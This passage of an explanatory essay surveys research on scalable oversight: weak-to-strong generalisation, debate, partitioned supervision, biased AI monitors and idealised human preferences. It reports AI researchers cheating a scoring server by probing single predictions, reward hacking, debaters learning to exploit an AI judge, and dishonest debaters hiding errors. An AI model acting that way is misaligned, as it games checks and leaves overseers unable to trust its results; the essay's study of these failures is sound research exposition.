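The AI researchers also tried to cheat. They could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, so they could find the answer to a test question by changing only that prediction and checking whether the score rose. On mathematics, one ignored the supervisor and relied on the most common answer to each problem, which was usually correct. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But the legitimate methods also depended on the server, because the AI researchers judged their ideas by its scores. A developer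 can't get such scores for outputs that people can't judge, because there are no known correct answers to compare them with.

### When truth isn't the most prominent feature

All these methods rely on the pretrained model to supply the right rule, and it may supply a different one. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Some methods used no labels, while others learned from labels on very easy statements about which of two numbers is larger and then judged harder statements.

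In one dataset of political statements rated by fact-checkers, a statement's truth was not correlated with whether it leaned left or right. When the researchers asked whether statements were factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched political leaning better than truth. The only exceptions were methods that combined many classifiers, and these didn't reliably help on other data.

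Another test added a sentence to each arithmetic problem saying that a professor favoured one of two answers, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra exclamation marks in one of the answers made much less difference, probably because the models represent them less prominently than a professor's opinion. The methods picked up what someone in the text believed, much as the human simulator does.

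They also mixed solutions to arithmetic problems with political value claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. A good method would score correct solutions high, wrong ones low and value claims in between. To check this, the full paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, measures how much of the overall variance in scores comes from within the arithmetic:

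relative confidence = ½ × variance of the arithmetic scores / variance of all the scores

Both kinds of claim count equally in the total. The measure would be close to 100% if every value claim received the same middling score, and 50% if the two sets of scores had the same distribution. Every method that used no labels for these questions scored below 60%. Some had partly learned to tell arithmetic from politics. Others treated value claims as ordinary facts, and one ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct. That method labels a few examples, uses them to prompt the model for more labels, and repeats. It is a relative of Internal Coherence Maximization that needs less compute.

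These experiments used simple methods, and none trained a student on a weaker model's labels. Few real tasks combine school arithmetic with questions about gun rights. But the method that favoured liberal answers did well on arithmetic, so a developer who tested it only on that would have had no warning of the bias. Canavan and colleagues call this a silent failure. A classifier trained on labels that marked the value claims as neither true nor false did much better. People can supply such labels even when they have no settled view on the claim, and a developer could ask for them on questions such as the 300-year career.

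### A ceiling needs a right answer

Good results on mathematics don't automatically support trusting a model's judgement on a question where people have no settled preference. The argument goes as follows:

1. The performance gap recovered compares three accuracies, and accuracy means agreement with a set of right answers.
2. In the experiments, researchers had those answers in advance, in the form of a known solution, the best chess move or a recorded human choice.
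3. The ceiling is the student trained on those answers, so nobody can train it without them.
4. Where people have no settled preference, no set of answers records what they prefer.
5. A model's verdict on such a question therefore can't close any part of a gap, and good results elsewhere don't show that the verdict is anyone's preference.

The fourth step applies to the 300-year career but not to the payroll program, where a right answer exists and payslips will eventually reveal it. For the program, past experiments are evidence, and the more closely they resemble the case, the stronger that evidence is. Burns and colleagues list two important differences. Future models that have learned from human text may predict people's mistakes very well, and so copy them more readily than the students copied the mistakes of small models. The benchmarks may also have been easier than they seemed, because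 related material had appeared in the students' pretraining text. To test the effect of this exposure, they had an older image classifier supervise image models pretrained without any labels. These students still recovered 40–60% of the gap, so prior exposure doesn't explain all of the improvement.

The second step creates a problem for the results on chat data, where the right answer is a recorded human choice. A perfect score there means that the student agrees with people as often as a model trained directly on their labels. If annotators preferred the faulty payroll program 80% of the time, the model trained on their labels would learn to prefer it too, and a student that rejected the program because of its fault would score lower. The score of 0.97 is therefore good evidence that a model can learn annotators' preferences from a poor teacher, but not that it can improve on the annotators.

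EleutherAI concludes that verifying good generalisation requires a signal more reliable than ordinary human labels. For some outputs that ordinary labellers cannot judge, developers can get this signal by paying experts to examine a small sample, or by waiting for results. If people have not formed a preference, more expertise may make them better informed without giving them a settled preference to check against.

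### A hard fact and an easy value

A natural reply is that many judgements seem too hard for annotators only because they combine a hard fact with an easy value. Annotators can't tell whether the payroll program handles clock changes, but they know that they want people to be paid correctly. A developer could let the model estimate the fact and take the value from the annotators:

score = P(no fault) × value without the fault + P(fault) × value with the fault

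In the earlier example, annotators valued the program at 1.79 without the fault and −2.20 with it. They put the chance of a fault at only 10%, so the program scored 1.39. If the model puts the chance at 90%, the score becomes 0.1 × 1.79 − 0.9 × 2.20 = −1.80. The score changes even though the annotators' values are the same and nobody has expressed a new preference.

This reply seems right for the payroll program and for much of the tenancy brief, where the main difficulty is whether the brief describes the law correctly. In these cases the model has to extend only one concept, truth, from questions people can answer to questions they can't. Jan Leike, one of Burns's co-authors, describes this aim in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. But he calls relying on this approach for tasks nobody can evaluate a "leap of faith on generalization", and would prefer to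 use it alongside other checks. The political statements show why, since asking for truth mostly produced political leaning.

The estimate also has to stay accurate under optimisation. Leike writes that the OpenAI team hadn't yet studied how accurate a reward model trained in this way remains when a policy is trained against it. Such a policy would favour programs whose faults the reward model fails to detect.

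The 300-year career also raises hard factual questions, which a model could help answer. In a workforce of constant size, about 2.5% of jobs open up each year if people hold a job for 40 years on average, and 0.5% if they hold it for 200. A model might also forecast how productivity and pay would change. Annotators would then know that young people would have a fifth as many openings, but even accurate forecasts wouldn't make it easier to decide how much that matters compared with letting people keep work they love.

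## Judgements made with AI help

A model trained on easy judgements has to extend them to hard cases by itself. A developer can instead help annotators judge the hard cases by giving them an AI assistant that searches, checks and argues. The resulting labels depend partly on the assistant, so they may not record the annotators' own judgement.

Suppose the sixty-page brief on tenancy law advises a tenant to stop paying rent until the landlord repairs the boiler. On page 41 it relies on a notice period of 14 days, which a later amendment raised to 28. A tenant who followed the advice would fall into arrears. An annotator who has an hour reads the summary and a few chapters, finds them clear, and approves the brief.

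### Three ways to find the error on page 41

Researchers proposed three main forms of help in 2018. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises one of these, amplification, as building a training signal for a hard question from the answers to easier ones. The annotator replaces "Is this brief sound?" with smaller questions, such as which laws the brief relies on and whether it quotes each one correctly. AI assistants answer these, splitting them further if needed, until one assistant compares page 41 with the current law and reports the mismatch. The annotator combines the answers into a verdict. The developer then trains a model to give such verdicts directly and uses that model as the assistant for harder questions.

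In recursive reward modelling, the developer first chooses tasks that annotators can judge, such as summarising a chapter or listing the laws it cites, and trains an AI assistant for each task on people's preference labels. An annotator then compares two briefs using the assistants' reports, and the developer trains a reward model for briefs on these comparisons. An AI system trained to write good briefs could later help people judge something larger, such as a proposed housing law.

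In debate, one AI defends the brief and another criticises it. The critic objects that the tenant would fall into arrears, and the defender points to the notice period on page 41. The critic replies that the period is out of date and quotes the amendment. The annotator now has to check one sentence of law instead of sixty pages. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from programming, in which a dispute about a large code change narrows to which version of a library is installed.

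| Method | What the annotator decides | What the annotator takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | How to split the question and combine the answers | The answers to the smaller questions |
| Recursive reward modelling | Which brief is better, given the reports | That the reports are accurate and leave out nothing important |
| Debate | The last point in dispute | That the critic attacked the weakest point |

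If the assistants supply only correct facts, the label still expresses the annotator's own preference. But one of the smaller questions might be whether the advice is too risky for this tenant. An assistant that answers that question also supplies part of the standard for judging the brief.

Each round of amplification also moves people further from the verdict, because the new assistants learn from verdicts that earlier assistants helped produce. Small errors can add up. If a verdict needs 120 answers and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 30%.

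### Whether assisted judges are more accurate

Debate has the most experimental evidence. In studies from 2023 and 2024, debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see, but without that advantage it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, review these studies and add a larger experiment with 507 people.

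Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft, and chose again after receiving help. About half began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In the debates, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for each statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single copy argued for one statement and answered questions. It defended the false statement as often as the true one.

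| Kind of help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, followed by a weighted vote within groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate and from weighted voting were statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each). However, the debate group started below 50%, so guessing at random would also have improved its accuracy. With about 100 people per condition, 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. The result is stronger evidence that debate weakens false beliefs than that it leads individuals to the truth.

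After debate, confident judgements were more likely to be right. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with three quarters of the 27.6% made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer might therefore keep only the confident labels. This would not have helped in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where a trained model made readers more confident in wrong answers, but those readers had no opponent to point out the faults in the answers.

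Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 over 896 sessions. Half the participants held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptical. Debate between two copies of GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single AI adviser left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%.

That flat average hides a large effect. The researchers assigned the adviser's side at random, and their figures can be regrouped by whether the adviser was right:

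| The adviser argued for | Sessions | Judge right before | Judge right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The false answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

The judges began equally accurate, but a random assignment moved their accuracy 47 points apart. Labels from these sessions would depend heavily on which side the adviser took and less on what the judges would have concluded from the evidence. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would think the adviser had made no difference.

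Debate reduces this problem by giving each side an advocate, but it doesn't remove the assistants' influence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* keeps the single adviser and limits the effect of its persuasiveness. People accept a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most one half for each check, regardless of the earlier results, a false claim passes ten checks less than 0.1% of the time. The method requires claims that people can check, such as "the notice period is 14 days".

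Many developers would rather use AI judges, which are cheaper, but the evidence that debate helps them is mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but reduced that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tested code and logic problems with checkable answers, suggests a reason. A critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In the pairings where debate didn't help, judges checked far less after receiving a critique. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

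The format of the AI help also affects judgements. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest AI judge's results by 6.3% on average but worsened two stronger judges' results by 3.7% and 2.8%.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses debate to produce the training reward. One AI proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues call their results the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a policy exploits faults in its reward. But they cite a study in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Because the judge is an AI, human judgement enters only through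 the judge's training and instructions.

### Errors that neither debater can find

Debate works on the brief because the critic can find page 41. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on debates they ran with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that the critic could tell was wrong without being able to locate the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

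The simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it has smaller prime factors, but finding them is far harder. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that no factor is below some number X and that none is above it. At least one of these must be false. But anyone who could reliably tell which one is false could also find the factors, so an honest debater can do no better than reply that there is a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can make the same reply to the honest proof.

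Suppose a defence of the brief has 1,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and neither debater can find it. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. A correct defence of a sound brief would look almost the same to the judge, since every step checked would be right. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't overturn its conclusion. They think the problem also limits amplification, and that many important decisions don't rest on arguments of either kind.

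Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply with different rules. A prover, Alice, divides the claim into parts. An estimator, Bob, gives each part a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the error. Alice then chooses a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues inside that part until it reaches a question that a person can answer. Alice scores only if she is right about the direction, and she scores more the further off Bob's probability is.

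Suppose Alice divides a faulty defence of the brief into five parts. One part contains an error that neither she nor Bob can find. Bob gives each part an 80% chance of being sound, but maintains that one is not. If Alice picks a sound part, Bob is wrong by only 20 percentage points. If she then divides that part into five, Bob gives each piece 96% and is wrong by at most 4 points. Alice gains little from hiding the error, because she can't find a place where Bob is badly wrong either.

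The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting many steps slightly. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, meaning one where small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion can be wrong with probability at most ρε, where the constant ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. The claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. By contrast, a legal argument that needs all of its 20 steps has ρ = 20.

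Under these assumptions, they prove that an honest Alice can win with a stable argument, and that Bob can on average defeat a dishonest Alice with effort comparable to hers. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem's original definition of stability. The guarantee of comparable effort also depends on dividing claims into few parts, because the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts. That factor is about 33,000 for five parts and about 10^18 for twenty.

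The reply makes obfuscation less rewarding, but it does so by rejecting unstable arguments, including true ones. It also assumes that the human judge answers the final questions correctly, which is reasonable when the question is the date of an amendment. A debate about the 300-year career would eventually reach a question such as whether a young person's chance of a post matters more than an older person's attachment to it, and the rules would treat the judge's answer as correct.

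### Experts who can only rule answers out

A developer could also ask people for only the part of the judgement they can make unaided. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) starts from the fact that experts can often reject an answer without knowing the right one. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't a heart disease without knowing what it is.

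Suppose a developer has many legal questions about which area of law a tenant's claim rests on. Each question has four possible answers (contract law, housing law, consumer law or human rights law), and exactly one is right. For each question, the developer picks one of four specialists at random, one from each field, and asks whether the claim belongs to their field. A "yes" gives the right answer, while a "no" rules out one wrong answer. Because the developer chose the specialist at random, each wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out.

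These rejections are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right. Let A be its accuracy and K the number of options. When the system is right, its answer is never the one ruled out. When it is wrong, its answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist rules out that particular one with probability 1/(K − 1). The rate r at which specialists rule out the system's answer is therefore:

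r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

Rearranging gives:

A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

With four options, if the system picks the rejected answer at a rate of 0.1, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7. Counting how often it avoids the rejected answer would give 0.9, which is too high because a wrong answer is usually not the one rejected.

Multiplying by K − 1 also magnifies errors. If experts' mistakes raised the rate from 0.10 to 0.12, the estimate would fall from 0.70 to 0.64. Rejections carry less information than full answers, so the developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many for the same precision. In this example, that is about 386 rejections in place of 100 full answers.

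Yin and colleagues tested the formula on existing benchmarks, creating the rejections from the known answers instead of collecting them from experts. On a set of medical abstracts, rejections gave an estimated accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from full labels. On a small set of Japanese company reports with 16 possible industries, the estimates were 10.8% from rejections and 19.4% from full labels, and the rejection estimate had a standard deviation of about 16 points. The researchers also used rejections to guide an automatic search for better AI systems, and the systems it found beat handmade designs. The tests show that the arithmetic works, but they don't measure how reliably real specialists would reject answers.

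Each rejection is the specialist's own judgement, since no assistant has argued for it. But the formula estimates accuracy over many questions and doesn't show whether the system is right about this tenant. It also requires each question to have exactly one right answer. Yin and colleagues accept that their labels lose their meaning when the boundary of what is true becomes ambiguous. People with no settled view about 300-year careers could still reject some rules, but nobody could use those rejections to estimate accuracy.

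### A biased monitor and a fixed goal

An assistant may also have aims of its own. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study this using the branch of economics that designs rules for people or systems with private information and different aims. In one of their examples, a weak AI monitor supervises a stronger AI agent. The agent chooses an action a, which might be how boldly a brief advises the tenant to act. The best action for the human, θ, depends on the circumstances, and only the agent observes it. The three parties lose more the further the action is from their own target:

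H: (a − θ)²

Agent: (a − θ − b)²

Monitor: (a − θ − w)²

Here b is the agent's bias and w is the monitor's. The monitor can see b, perhaps by reading the agent's reasoning, but it can't see θ. If the monitor can set the agent's rewards freely, it offers a reward of −2(b − w)a. This replaces the agent's bias with the monitor's, so the agent chooses θ + w.

Suppose θ is 0.5, the agent's bias is 0.3 and the monitor's is 0.1. Without the monitor, the agent chooses 0.8 and the human loses 0.09. With the monitor setting rewards, the agent chooses 0.6 and the human loses 0.01. But an unbiased agent would have chosen 0.5 on its own, and the monitor would have made the result worse. So giving the monitor more power is worthwhile only when the agent is likely to be biased enough.

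Bergemann and colleagues then prove that the human can do better by restricting the monitor to a menu of rewards, each suited to one level of agent bias. If the monitor picks a reward that doesn't match the agent's true bias, the agent will sometimes take an extreme action, and the monitor will lose more from that action than it could gain from the mismatch. The monitor therefore does best by choosing the matching reward, and the agent chooses exactly θ. The human needs to know a limit on the monitor's bias, but not its exact size or direction.

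This is a strong result for a human who already has a goal. But the model fixes the human's loss, (a − θ)², in advance, and the monitor can't change it. When people have no settled preference, the dispute is over whether a target like θ exists. The model also can't represent a monitor that changes what people want. If months of working with the monitor led someone to want θ + w, that person would see no loss, and the oversight would appear to have worked perfectly.

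### Revealing a preference or creating one

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) centres on this kind of change. Kanwal and Tran draw on research showing that people often construct preferences while answering, and they argue that asking for a preference is itself an intervention. In their model, a person's preferences and beliefs at each step depend on the person's previous state, what the AI did, and how the designers arranged the interaction. An assistant that helps someone judge a brief can therefore change the preferences that the next label records.

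Sometimes the distinction is clear, as when the annotator already wanted the tenant to stay out of arrears and the assistant only pointed out the amendment. But in the case of the 300-year career, the annotator may favour career limits if the assistant describes a young applicant who has waited eighty years for a post, and may oppose them if it describes a surgeon forced out of work.

Kanwal and Tran discuss earlier work by Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024), who showed that once an AI system can influence preferences, a developer has to decide which preferences count. On this analysis, learning from demonstrations favours people's early preferences, while RLHF favours the judgements they make after the interaction. One cautious rule is to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might hold. But if a person wants limits before talking to the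 assistant and opposes them afterwards, having limits and not having them each fail by one of the two standards. Kanwal and Tran point out that following this rule would often mean doing nothing.

A developer can at least test how much the help affects the verdict. Annotators could be randomly assigned to assistants built on different pretrained models, with the order of the arguments also varied. With invented numbers, the results might be:

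| | Assistant X, case in favour first | Assistant X, case in favour last | Assistant Y, case in favour first | Assistant Y, case in favour last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the faulty payroll program | 90% | 89% | 91% | 90% |
| Limit careers to 50 years | 70% | 52% | 48% | 30% |

The verdict on the payroll program hardly changes, which suggests that both assistants helped people apply a standard they already had. On careers, the choice of assistant shifts the result by 22 points, and the order of the cases shifts it by 18. A developer who used only assistant X and always presented the case for limits first would record a 70% majority that the other conditions don't support.

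Agreement between assistants is weaker evidence if pretraining gave them the same leaning. The developer should therefore include a group of people with human advisers and a group with no help. This comparison also fits Kanwal and Tran's proposal to limit how far and how fast a system shifts people's preferences relative to a baseline. They don't specify the baseline, but suggest it might be a human tutor for an educational system.

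Another of their conditions is that people still endorse the outcome later. Six months later, the developer could tell annotators about the other assistants and the other order, and ask whether they stand by their verdict. Regret would be good evidence that the help had misled them. Endorsement is harder to interpret, because people tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their original preference was weak. If annotators who had used X still favoured limits and those who had used Y still opposed them, both groups would have settled preferences, but the assistants would have helped create those preferences.

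### Everyone learns from someone

One objection to this standard is that it would disqualify nearly all human judgement. Patients rely on doctors, jurors listen to lawyers, and most people's views about work and fairness come partly from parents, teachers and friends. We still consider a tenant's decision their own after a solicitor has explained the law to them. Kanwal and Tran likewise hold that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself.

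Relying on an assistant doesn't alone make a judgement someone else's. A preference that an assistant helped create can become fully the annotator's own, just as a person's love of opera can be their own even if an aunt bought their first ticket. Requiring people to judge the brief without help would only make their labels less informed.

Human advice comes from many sources. If a thousand annotators each discussed career limits with a different friend, the friends would push in different directions, and much of their influence would cancel out. If they all used the same AI assistant, it would push them all the same way, and the reward model would learn that shift as if it were their shared opinion. The developer might then use the trained policy as the next assistant, so later annotators would get advice with the same leaning from the system they were supposed to judge. While a tenant who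 distrusts one solicitor can ask another, annotators usually have to use the assistant the developer gives them.

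## What people would prefer if they knew more

An annotator who relies on the developer's assistant hears only one version of the case for the tenancy brief. Nobody has time to hear every version, read every relevant statute and think it all over. But a developer could try to predict what the annotator would prefer after doing all that, and train the reward model on the prediction instead of the label. The score would then be an estimate of the annotator's idealised preference. If this worked, the score could reflect what annotators want even for outputs they never saw or couldn't have judged.

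### An adviser with your aims and better information

Philosophers developed this idea as an account of what is good for a person. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and reasoned without error. David Lewis proposed in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) that something is a value if we would want to want it after imagining it as fully as possible. Connie Rosati called such accounts ideal adviser theories.

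The developer needs to predict what the better-informed person would advise the annotator to choose, which can differ from what that person would choose for their own use. In an example Michael Smith uses, a squash player is furious after losing badly. A calm, fully rational version of the player would shake the winner's hand. But the real player would probably hit the winner if he got that close, so the calm version would advise him to leave the court. Similarly, a payroll engineer, who can correct the affected payslips by hand, might happily use the program with the overtime fault but still advise the annotator against it.

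Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, turned a similar idea into a proposed goal for a superintelligent AI. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. It is actually in box B. Yudkowsky's term for the sense in which Fred wants box B is his "volition", and someone who knows where the diamond is and hands over box A isn't really helping him. For humanity as a whole, the AI would work out what people would wish for under several changes:

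- If they "knew more", as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- If they "thought faster", which also covers thinking better.
- If they were more like the people they wish they were. Fred may want to kill Steve out of hatred, but also want to be someone who doesn't act on hatred.
- If they "had grown up farther together", since people form their views in company.

The AI would act only where the resulting wishes converge and agree, and people's wishes would also determine how to do the extrapolation. A strong and consistent wish of 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one of 60%, because agreement isn't decided by majority vote.

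Yudkowsky also suggested three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and called them provisional. They are useful for labels too:

| Measure | What makes it high | Payroll program | 300-year career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | The result depends on chance or on things nobody can predict | Low | Probably high |
| Muddle | The person would object to either outcome | Low | High for someone who would resent a limit and also resent not having one |
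| Distance | The result is hard to explain to the person as they are now | Short, since one sentence about the fault is enough | Possibly very long |

### The argument for extending labels

Applied to preference labels, the argument goes like this:

1. Annotators want outputs that are good by their own standards, and a label is their attempt to pick one.
2. When a label rests on ignorance, haste or bad reasoning, what the annotator would choose without those defects is a better guide to what they want.
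3. For any output, there is a fact about what the annotator would prefer with full information and careful reflection.
4. That fact doesn't depend much on arbitrary details, such as the order in which the annotator learns things.
5. The annotator, as they are now, has good reason to accept the result.
6. An AI system can predict the result accurately enough to train on.
7. So a score that predicts it expresses the annotator's preferences, including preferences about outputs the annotator never saw or couldn't judge.

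The opening claim is true of most annotators who take the job seriously, but not of bored workers who click at random. The claim about ignorance and haste is very plausible for the payroll program, and Fred's diamond illustrates it well. The other assumptions are harder to defend.

### Lives that one adviser can't compare

To compare two ways of living, a fully informed adviser may need to know what it is like to live each one, as well as the facts about them. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single person could know this about every life they might lead, because some experiences depend on not having had others. His example is a sheltered Amish life. Part of what that life is like is not knowing what the outside world offers, and an adviser who remembers several other lives can't have that experience.

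A defender might let the adviser live each life in turn, forget it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that anyone could take in so many lives at once and still judge them sensibly. The adviser might also view an ordinary human life with horror, as we might view life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the real person would be better off dead.

Rosati added in 1995 that what a life is like depends on the character of the person living it. A quiet life is different for a restless person than for a contented one. An adviser with the traits needed to appreciate one life may lack those needed to appreciate another. If we remove all such traits from the adviser, it is hard to see why the adviser still represents this particular person.

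These objections are strong, but they don't apply to every comparison. Nobody has to live both lives to know that a day spent reading a good book is better than a day spent being attacked by baboons. An annotator can learn about the overtime fault and still appreciate a program that lacks it. The objections apply much more strongly to the 300-year career, where one person has done the same work for two centuries and can hardly imagine being without it, while another has waited eighty years for a first post. An adviser who remembered both lives would not see either as the person living it does.

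Some supporters of extrapolation would replace the single adviser with a parliament. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, developed along different paths, and let them vote and trade. No single mind would then have to hold every experience, but somebody would have to decide which versions get seats and how they vote. Supporters also point out that the parliament only has to provide decent evidence of what is good for the person, not define it. That is a fair reply when something else determines what is good for the person, such as a settled aim they already have.

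### The last argument heard

Even someone who eventually learns everything has to learn it in some order. On a factual question, the order shouldn't change a good reasoner's conclusion. Suppose an annotator puts the odds of a fault in the payroll program at 1 to 9. A failed test multiplies the odds by 6, and a suspicious line of code multiplies them by 3. The odds become 18 to 9, or a 67% chance of a fault, whichever piece of evidence comes first.

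Nothing guarantees this for values. Suppose an annotator's support for limiting careers is measured from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. Hearing the case for limits moves the annotator halfway from their current view to 1, and hearing the case against moves them halfway to 0.

- For, then against: 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375
- Against, then for: 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625

Both annotators have heard the same two arguments, but one ends up opposed and the other in favour. Even if they keep hearing the two arguments in alternation, their support settles into a cycle between 1/3 and 2/3, so their final view depends on when they stop.

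People don't necessarily follow this rule, and someone who noticed the pattern might correct for it. But where people start can affect where they end up, as it did in Ariely and colleagues' auctions. Larger life choices may have similar effects. For example, reading the Stoics at twenty may change how someone responds to later books.

Smith expected fully rational people to converge on the same wants, while Lewis allowed that they might not. Yudkowsky planned for both possibilities. When extrapolations of what people would want diverge, the AI would keep their options open and wait for them to decide. If the results were too chaotic, it would stop or ask a programmer instead of guessing. This is sensible, but an ordinary reward model can't do it because it gives every output a number. A developer would need a reward model that can leave two outputs unranked.

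### Whether to obey your better-informed self

Even if the extrapolation gave a single answer, why should the person accept it? The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised this question in 2021. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy and access to all information. This being wants to fill the world with machines that bounce light in intricate patterns, and can't explain the appeal in terms Carlsmith would understand. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but the being warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith might be missing something precious, or the process that produced the being might have replaced his values.

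Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no false statements or errors in logic. An altruist who learns that it would have this effect on them too might reasonably call it brainwashing, even though they would think it had opened their eyes once they had read it. "Full information" seems to include the novel, but that alone doesn't show which view is right.

The developer therefore has to say which ways of changing a person count as improvements. Carlsmith considers three ways to do this and finds problems with each:

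- The developer could pick a procedure without consulting the person. Information is the best candidate, but it doesn't settle how to weigh one value against another, and extra requirements such as empathy or calm bring in values of their own.
- The developer could use the procedure the person currently endorses. But people may be torn about that as well, or endorse a procedure that would lock in their mistakes.
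- The developer could use the procedure the person would endorse after idealisation. This is circular, and a circle is too easy to complete. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

The philosopher David Enoch raised a related problem in 2005. We charge a watch's battery because we want the watch to match the time, which doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we wouldn't have that reason to charge it. Similarly, if an annotator's attitudes alone make an output good for them, it isn't obvious why the attitudes they would have if they were better informed should count for more than the ones they have now.

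Someone who thinks values come from our own attitudes can reply that we want the thing itself, not our mistaken picture of it. The annotator wants a program that pays people properly, so a true description of the program shows whether it does. This is a good answer for the payroll program, but it doesn't explain why the altruist should defer to the egoist they would become.

Carlsmith concludes that he would treat possible future selves as advisers to be trusted to different degrees, not as authorities. Deciding how far to trust them is partly deciding who to be. On this view, an extrapolated label can be excellent advice to an annotator without being a record of what the annotator already prefers.

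### Choices that hold in every frame

Economists have had a similar dispute about how to judge a policy when people's choices depend on how a question is asked. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that doesn't require a theory of what people really want. A frame is any feature of the situation, such as wording or order, that affects the choice without changing the options. Under their rule, option x is better than option y for a person if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame and whatever other options are available.

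Take one annotator and three rules about work in a world of 300-year lives. N sets no limit on careers, L limits them to 50 years, and O lets employers own their workers. One frame asks whether the law should force people out of jobs they do well. The other asks whether a few people should block a post for two centuries. Suppose the annotator chooses as follows:

| Options on offer | "Forced out" frame | "Blocked post" frame |
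|---|---|---|
| N and L | N | L |
| N and O | N | N |
| L and O | L | L |
| N, L and O | N | L |

The annotator never chooses O when N or L is available, so both are better than O. The rule doesn't rank N against L, because the annotator chooses N in one frame and L in the other. A reward model built on this rule would score O below N and L but have no basis for scoring one of them above the other.

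The rule also gives no answer about the payroll program at first, because someone who hasn't heard about the fault picks the faulty program and someone who has heard about it picks the other one. Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. If the developer discards choices made in ignorance of the fault, the rule ranks the program without the fault higher.

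A developer can create a verdict by discarding frames or remove one by adding them. Here, the verdict is L if the developer discards the "forced out" frame and N if they discard the "blocked post" frame. But neither frame gives the annotator a false belief, so the reason for discarding choices about the payroll program doesn't apply to either.

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that behavioural economists often picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that causes errors. On that view, the economist's task is to remove the shell and recover the preferences inside. They denied that psychology gives us any reason to believe such an agent exists.

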